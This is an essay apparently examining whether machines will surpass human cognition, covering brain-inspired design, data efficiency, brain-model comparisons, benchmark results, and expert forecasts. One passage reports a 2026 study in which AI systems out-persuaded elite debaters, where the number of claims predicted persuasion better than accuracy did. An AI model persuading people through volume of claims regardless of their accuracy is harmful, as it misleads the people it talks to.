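If a mind's architecture depended on only 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether signals can travel backwards, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible architectures. Evolution has tried only a small fraction of them, since all vertebrate brains are variations on a plan that is about 500 million years old. A quite different arrangement works for the octopus, which has about two-thirds of its 500 million neurons in its arms. Some organisms solve problems without neurons. Dehghani and Levin (2024), in *Bio-inspired AI*, cite a slime mould that finds the shortest path to food through a maze, and conclude that "biology should inspire, not constrain, AI design".

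The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the unexplored part of the space is the most interesting. In a passage quoted in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, he predicts that our most important thinking machines will be "those that think what we can't think".

Nearly all of the 10³⁰ architectures would probably do nothing useful, though, just as most ways of assembling an engine's parts would produce something that doesn't run. The objection makes premise 1 more plausible, because a better mind could have a very different design from ours. But it doesn't support premise 2, because engineers who don't copy the brain have a vast space to search and little idea where to start.

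### Copying, borrowing and ignoring

Engineers can use biology in different ways, and the brain's success tells them more in some cases than in others.

| Use of biology | What engineers keep | What the brain's success still shows | What they have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (whole brain emulation) | The neurons and connections of a particular brain, in a detailed computer model | A sufficiently accurate copy will do what the brain does | How much detail is enough, and how to record it |
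| Borrowing | A few principles, such as learning by changing connections | These principles can be part of a mind | What else a mind needs |
| Ignoring | Only the goal | Some arrangement of matter can think | Which other arrangements can |

Whole brain emulation requires the least understanding of how thinking works. In 2024 a large team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out a lot, including how connections change as the animal learns. Biologists published the wiring of a 302-neuron worm in 1986, and there is still no generally accepted simulation of everything the worm does.

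The human brain shows that a physical system can think at the human level, and copying it makes the fullest use of that evidence, though it gives little help in surpassing that level. Engineers could run an emulated brain faster, but they would have to understand it to improve its judgement.

The less a design resembles the brain, the weaker the brain's success is as evidence that the design will work. Suppose each feature engineers leave out has an independent 5% chance of being essential. The chance that they have kept everything essential is then about 60% if they leave out 10 features (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% if they leave out 50. These invented numbers are probably too pessimistic, because engineers can replace a missing feature with something else that does the same job. But it is hard to cite the brain as proof that a machine will work while also arguing that the machine needn't resemble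 it.

Biology is most useful as evidence that an ability is possible when no machine has yet shown that ability. After the Wright brothers flew in 1903, nobody had to point to birds to show that a heavier-than-air machine could fly.

### What engineers borrowed from the brain

Artificial neural networks began as a model of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. A unit in a modern network does something similar. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and applies a simple function f:

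y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Training changes the weights, much as learning changes the strength of connections between neurons.

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's brain that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Engineers borrowed this idea for convolutional networks, which detect small patterns first and combine them into larger ones. A unit connected to every point of a greyscale image 224 points wide and 224 high needs 50,176 weights. A convolutional unit connected to a patch three points wide and three high needs nine, and the network uses the same nine everywhere in the image. As far as anyone knows, brains can't copy connection strengths from one place to another like this, so engineers added that part themselves.

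Large language models use a later design, the transformer, which is less like the brain. Like the brain, a transformer stores information in the strengths of a vast number of connections. It learns by predicting the next token, and recordings of brain activity suggest that people also predict upcoming words. But a transformer can compare each new token directly with every earlier one in its input. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, that is about 500,000 comparisons. A person can't remember the last 1,000 words exactly and has to rely on a summary that changes as the conversation goes on.

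Brains and transformers also learn differently. Training programs use a method called backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. A synapse has no obvious way to get this information. However, in 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that simple artificial networks can learn even when the error signals come back through fixed random connections. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, whereas a brain keeps learning for life.

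These differences make it hard to use the brain to prove that transformers can reach every human ability. The two systems share a few general principles, but nobody knows whether those are the ones that matter.

### Does more computation beat imitation?

The best-known remark against copying nature is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They wrote that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. They added that aeronautics textbooks don't define the goal as building a machine that pigeons would mistake for another pigeon.

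Biology can be a useful source of ideas, even though the pigeon joke is a good argument against making imitation the goal. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and he and his brother Orville controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. Aerodynamics helped them see which features of a bird to copy. AI engineers have no comparable theory of thinking, so they have to guess which features of the brain are worth copying.

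In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, drew a broader conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back. Methods that can use ever more computation eventually do better, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He thought search and learning were the two methods that scale in this way.

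Chess was one of Sutton's main examples. Many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers gave up hand-written rules for finding edges and shapes. Sutton wrote that modern vision networks kept only convolution and a few similar ideas.

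Even convolution, a principle borrowed from biology, soon seemed useful mainly when training data was scarce. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer to images, with very few built-in assumptions about how images work. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million.

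Sutton's argument is mainly about the contents of minds, such as rules for playing chess or ideas about space. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can", so he had no objection to a learning method that resembles ours. His own field draws heavily on animal research. He and Andrew Barto developed a rule by which a program learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and what happened next. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and others found that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal a very similar difference. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger argument against copying what people know than against copying how brains learn.

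Much of the brain's complexity may also have little to do with thinking well. Besides the drawbacks of a larger brain, Kokotajlo gives several reasons why evolution would favour an intricate design even if a simple one worked. A longer childhood would give an animal more experience to learn from, but also a greater risk of being eaten, so evolution favoured built-in instincts. Selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding clever modules took little extra effort. He also suggests that most of the complexity may serve to make us want what evolution favoured, not to make us capable. A very simple brain that could learn anything might have no interest in raising children. AI developers also have to get their machines to want the right things, but those are not the things evolution favoured.

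### The case for studying brains

Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues (2022), including some of the best-known people in machine learning, make the opposite case in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They call for a large research programme to identify the principles of biological intelligence and use them in machines. They point out that convolutional networks and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) drew on neuroscience, and that even attention, the transformer's method of comparing tokens, was loosely inspired by the brain. But the borrowed findings are often decades old, and Zador and colleagues think AI researchers are missing a great deal that neuroscientists have learned since.

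Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and primates, using recordings of each animal's behaviour and brain. Because perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and abstract thought took very little time, Zador and colleagues infer that going from animal to human intelligence would be a much smaller step than matching animals.

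AI hasn't developed in that order. By 2026 language models were writing mathematical proofs, while no robot could do everything a squirrel does. This counts against the claim that engineers need to match animals first. They may still need to match them eventually, because a machine that surpassed us in every domain would have to perceive and move as well as reason.

Another argument for studying brains is that tight constraints produce good solutions. Akarca writes in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* that brains have to save material, space and time, so evolution often finds highly efficient ways to learn and make decisions. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving the units of an artificial network positions in an imaginary three-dimensional space, penalising long connections, and training the network on a simple navigation task. The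 network learned the task and developed several features found in brains, including clusters of densely interconnected units.

That experiment suggests that some features of brains are responses to limits on wiring. It doesn't show that these features improve thinking when wiring is plentiful. A phone or a robot with a small battery has constraints somewhat like an animal's, so the brain may be a good guide for its designers. A data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain, and the best design for it may be quite different.

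If separate lineages evolve the same design, that is better evidence that the design is good. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that the two groups have similar sensory circuits, but that the neurons in them form in different places and at different times. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately in each group. But both lineages used neurons, so the result is stronger evidence about how best to use neurons than about how best to use silicon.

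Even if brains contain good designs, engineers may be unable to copy them directly. Stanley (2013), in *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains*, argued that some subtleties of neural organisation may be impossible to reproduce realistically without evolutionary algorithms. In that case, engineers would have to imitate evolution as well as the brain.

### Data efficiency as a test case

The clearest thing that brains have and machines lack may be data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. By the age of 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Frontier developers rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

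27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000.

A child would have to listen for about 3.5 million years to hear that much. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) put the gap at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it has probably grown since then.

This comparison overstates how efficiently children learn, because Qwen3 has to learn 119 languages and dialects and a great deal of science, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. It also counts only words. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. At 13 waking hours a day, one eye would send about 280 terabytes by the age of 13, roughly twice as much as Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens at four bytes each. But blind children also learn to speak well, so seeing can't be the main reason children need so few words.

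Frank lists other possible explanations, including concepts that children already have and the social nature of what they hear. Evolution may have provided some of this knowledge, but it couldn't have provided much detail. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 775 megabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Whatever children inherit must therefore be compact, perhaps a good learning rule and some useful biases. That might encourage engineers, although a short answer isn't always easy to find. For example, no one has publicly factored RSA-2048, though its factors would fit on a postcard.

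The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests whether better methods can narrow the gap. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

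The best model reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. That model dates from 2024, before the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the contest's leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 contest did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

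For ordinary grammar, most of the gap between children and language models may come from wasteful training rather than from anything special about children. The models do worse on harder tests. To turn "the man who is tall is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn this early, but language models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on such questions. Bazin and colleagues note that children have adult-like grammar by five, when they have heard about 50 million words, mostly without having the same speech repeated to them ten times.

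Imitating childhood hasn't helped language models much. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP, a grammar test, than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents tend to do, didn't consistently improve results either. Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or the training objective worked best. One participant, however, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, thinks some inspiration from how people acquire language can help.

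In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. This and two other changes raised their score 11 points above the baseline and put their model first in the contest's new multilingual category when they submitted it. But the model that prepared the text was trained on far more words than any child hears, so the result doesn't show that a machine could do as well from 100 million words alone.

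Developers can also use more computation to reduce the amount of data they need. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained groups of larger models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and combined their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this would match their standard method trained on about five times as much data. That is a large gain for a single project, but engineers would need to multiply nearly eight such gains together to make up a factor of 270,000.

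Kokotajlo set two conditions for a sceptic's argument based on data efficiency. Machines must need data efficiency to surpass us, and engineers must find it hard to obtain even with large enough networks and enough training.

He sketched how data efficiency might meet both. There is plenty of data on driving lorries, but very little on leading an army or running a particular company. A machine that learned such a job slowly would make serious mistakes, and the world might change before it finished learning. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data, and making networks a few orders of magnitude larger might not solve the problem. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible but wrong case about the energy efficiency or steering of birds.

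The first condition now looks doubtful for many tasks, because a trained model can learn from text in its prompt without changing its weights. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Its training had been inefficient and enormous in scale, but it produced a fairly efficient learner. However, the model loses what it learned when the text is removed from its prompt, which would be a serious weakness in someone who had to learn a job over several years.

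This quick learning also requires a lot of training first. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't learn reliably from examples in a prompt, and they cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. The second condition is therefore still open. Nobody has built a machine that learns as much as a child from as few words, but developers with trillions of words available have had little reason to make it their main goal. They will have more reason as they run out of new text.

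### Do trained networks become like brains anyway?

If very different systems reach similar solutions when they learn the same task, engineers may arrive at something like the brain without copying it. Researchers test whether networks and brains reach similar solutions by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They find a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the network's, then check it on pictures or sentences they didn't use to find it.

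Early results suggested that better networks were more like brains. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a part of the macaque brain that recognises objects. They had selected the networks for performance, without fitting them to the brain data first.

But in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became still more accurate, they became worse at predicting neurons in the same area. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. A model's resemblance to the brain's language areas grows as it learns grammar, then levels off while the model goes on learning about the world. This may be partly because people use other parts of the brain for much of that knowledge.

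Training data also affects how closely a model resembles the brain. In 2025, Josephine Raugel and colleagues compared versions of DINOv3, Meta's image model, with recordings of human brains. Larger models and those trained for longer resembled the brain more, and training on photographs of everyday human scenes produced a closer match than training on satellite or cell images. Some of the convergence therefore probably comes from giving machines the kind of experience that people have, so it may be weaker evidence of what every good mind must be like.

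Good prediction is also a fairly weak test of similarity, because a flexible formula can find a match between systems that work differently. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard. A model should behave like a person, and its internal activity should be at least as close to a human brain's as one human brain's is to another's. They add that the brain is "not necessarily the ceiling of intelligence". Their test measures how closely a machine resembles a human, so a machine that thought better than any person would fail the behavioural part.

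## How far have machines already surpassed human cognition?

To find out whether machines think better than humans, we have to compare what each can do, because how closely a machine resembles a brain doesn't determine how well it thinks. Some people doubt that minds can be ranked at all.

### Is there a single scale for minds?

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expected machines to beat us on many dimensions, but he didn't expect any one machine to beat us on all of them.

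A small example with invented scores shows the problem. Suppose that thinking has only two dimensions, mathematics and long projects.

| | Mathematics | Long projects | Total if mathematics counts for 70% | Total if mathematics counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 40 | 78.5 | 56.5 |
| Person | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |

The machine leads if mathematics counts for more than about 53% of the total, and otherwise the person does. More testing wouldn't settle which is more intelligent, because the only disagreement is about how much each ability should count.

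The ambiguity disappears if one mind leads on every dimension. If the machine improved to 81 on long projects, it would lead on all of them and have the higher total under any weights. An adult is more intelligent than a two-year-old in roughly this sense. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning, but a very demanding one. Bostrom requires superiority only in "virtually all domains", so somebody has to decide which domains a superintelligence may fail in.

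Kelly thinks that no machine will be best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. That is true when resources are fixed. But a modern phone is a better camera, calculator and map than the separate gadgets of 1990, and a data centre doesn't share the brain's limits.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to put every possible mind on one scale. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

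Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, that gives rewards totaling at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards for every environment a computer could simulate.

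Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's scale because it can only play chess. They rank it below a crude program that just records which actions have led to reward, since that program would get a little reward in many simple environments.

The formula can't be used as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. It also doesn't avoid the problem of weights. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice of language can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid.

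*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
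| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a high total hide a disastrous gap. A system that can't retain anything new between sessions still gets full credit for its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that a system scoring 90 with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Hendrycks definition requires parity across that whole profile, so none of the systems they tested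 passes.

The total also can't show how far a machine has surpassed humans. GPT-5 already scored all 10 points for mathematics, and a much better model would also get 10. The scores measure how much of an educated adult's cognition a machine has matched, so we need other tests to see where machines are ahead.

### Where machines are ahead

Mathematics is the clearest case. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Only about 11% of the 630 human contestants won gold, though a few of them scored higher than the models.

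FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. It is a set of research-level problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that had defeated every model, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

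The human baseline for these problems is less clear. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 problems from FrontierMath's easier tiers to eight teams of mathematicians and other experts, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%. It is very unlikely that any one person could match Astra on Tier 4. But each problem's author already knew the answer, so Astra's result shows a machine surpassing any individual mathematician at this kind of problem, not mathematicians as a group.

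The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how quickly a player can work out an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, gets no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

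Astra could have scored about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people playing for the first time. The scoring formula in *Schema* (2026) divides the number of actions those people took on each level by the number the machine took, then squares the result. A machine that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs 26% more gets about 63% (1/1.26²). The score can't exceed 100%, so it can't show how far a machine is ahead of people.

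Astra scored 62.7% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. It scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one is arguably a fairer measure of Astra's ability, since nobody tests people without their normal ways of remembering. With OpenAI's software, Astra roughly matches a person who is new to the games.

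More surprisingly, AI has also outperformed human experts at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how much their agreement with a policy changed on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

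The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, to match the debaters. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, down from about 37 at full speed. The AI looks like Vinge's "weakly superhuman" mind, which is ahead of ours only in speed. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so being more persuasive than people doesn't mean being right more often.

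When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the same people five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study also covers only text, and a good canvasser talking to someone in person may be much harder to beat.

### Where machines fall short

Machines can easily do many of the small steps that make up office jobs, but they often fail to finish the whole sequence. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested models on 108 realistic computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim through an awkward company website while new emails arrive. Skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and two people completed each one to check that it was possible. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the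 test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

The models rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Later scores look much higher, but companies often report partial credit. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, less than half the time a person takes. Steel.dev, which keeps a list of results, marks this as a partial score. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% for partial credit and 41.7% for full completion, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. In November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version of the test, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI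 Models* (2026).

Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and a model can pass nearly all of them without finishing the task. If it passed each checkpoint 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish only 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷). In practice failures cluster, so a model completes some tasks perfectly and fails many checkpoints on others. Epoch AI charts full completion and keeps the partial score alongside it. Full completion is the better guide to whether a machine can replace someone, because a nearly finished task can be useless to an employee, who won't be reimbursed for an expense claim that is only 90% submitted.

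Open-ended research is harder for machines because nobody can tell them exactly what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computers for experiments. Claude did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed its two papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

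The agents started with ideas similar to the researchers', then tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They got dozens of reviews from other AI systems, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. They finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

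Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The standard was also high, since most people couldn't write an acceptable paper for a leading AI conference, and the original authors had taken months. So the experiment shows that these models were worse than good researchers in mid-2026, but it provides little evidence of how they compare with most people.

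Reliability is another weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 62.5% of the questions in a test for financial and data analysts correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt. An analyst who was wrong one time in eleven might keep her job if she knew when to ask for help, but if a model is equally confident in every answer, someone else has to check them all.

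A low machine score on a test doesn't always mean that a person would do better. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, tests chip design, biology, law, trading and other valuable work. The best model scored 12%, which leaves machines plenty of room to improve. But nobody is an expert in all of those fields, so an individual person might well score lower.

In physical work, machines do best where people have arranged the surroundings for them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, or about 40 failures per 1,000 parts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is impressive for a robot, but sorting parts is only a small portion of what a factory worker can do, and she can also cook dinner in a kitchen she has never seen.

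### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. A curve of this form describes how often the system succeeds:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. It refers to how long the work takes a person, and the machine may finish much sooner.

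METR's first estimates for GPT-5, in August 2025, were a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points has a b of about 0.81 and reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. This extrapolates well beyond the range where the curve is accurate, but it shows why a machine that can sometimes complete tasks that take a person two hours may still need constant supervision.

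The time horizon has grown very quickly, doubling about eight times in three years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put it at at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in what AI could do, as opposed to what people spent on it. There is now some evidence of such growth, at least on this measure.

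METR can no longer tell how long the best models' horizons are. It needs plenty of tasks that a model usually fails to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the strongest models now complete most of the set. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR has to design them and then find out how long skilled people take.

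A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't carry over to every kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), but the later Opus 4.8 fully completed only a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take people about 1.6 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. A shorter task can be harder in some ways if it lacks these, or if it changes partway through, as an expense claim might.

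### What do forecasters expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that does better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected it by 2047.

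The 2050 date implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by then, if there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050. This figure is rough because the medians of two different questions may come from different people. However, the Institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Because the wording shifted the forecast by 69 years, these results are weak evidence for any particular date.

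Prominent sceptics mostly dispute how and when machines will surpass human cognition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). But he has long said that machines of some kind will eventually surpass us. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, Expansión reported the same month in *AGI has arrived*. Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition, which requires a machine to match people at all ten abilities, so excellent mathematics can't make up for poor memory.

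Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, is more pessimistic. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, taken partly from law and anthropology, and argues that larger models alone can't meet them, however well they do on tests. He may be right about what general intelligence is, but a machine could still surpass us at most kinds of thinking without it, just as lorries replaced horses even though they can't heal as horses do.

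A median forecast of 80% leaves a one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Even a forecast of 99.9% wouldn't show that AGI is inevitable, because an inevitable outcome would happen whatever people chose. A couple who have booked their wedding for tomorrow will almost certainly marry, because we expect them both to go ahead, but either of them can still refuse.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a lasting international ban, and thinks AGI would arrive this century with probability 30% under a ban and 86% without one. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.86, or about 80%. This matches the median expert's forecast, but she also thinks a ban would probably work. AGI would be inevitable this century only if its probabilities with and without a ban were both 100%, and neither can be worked out from the overall 80% alone.

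The AI Impacts survey is even less suitable as evidence of inevitability. It asked researchers to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, which rules out most of the things that could stop machines from surpassing humans. The researchers were therefore estimating when machines would surpass human workers if nothing went badly wrong.
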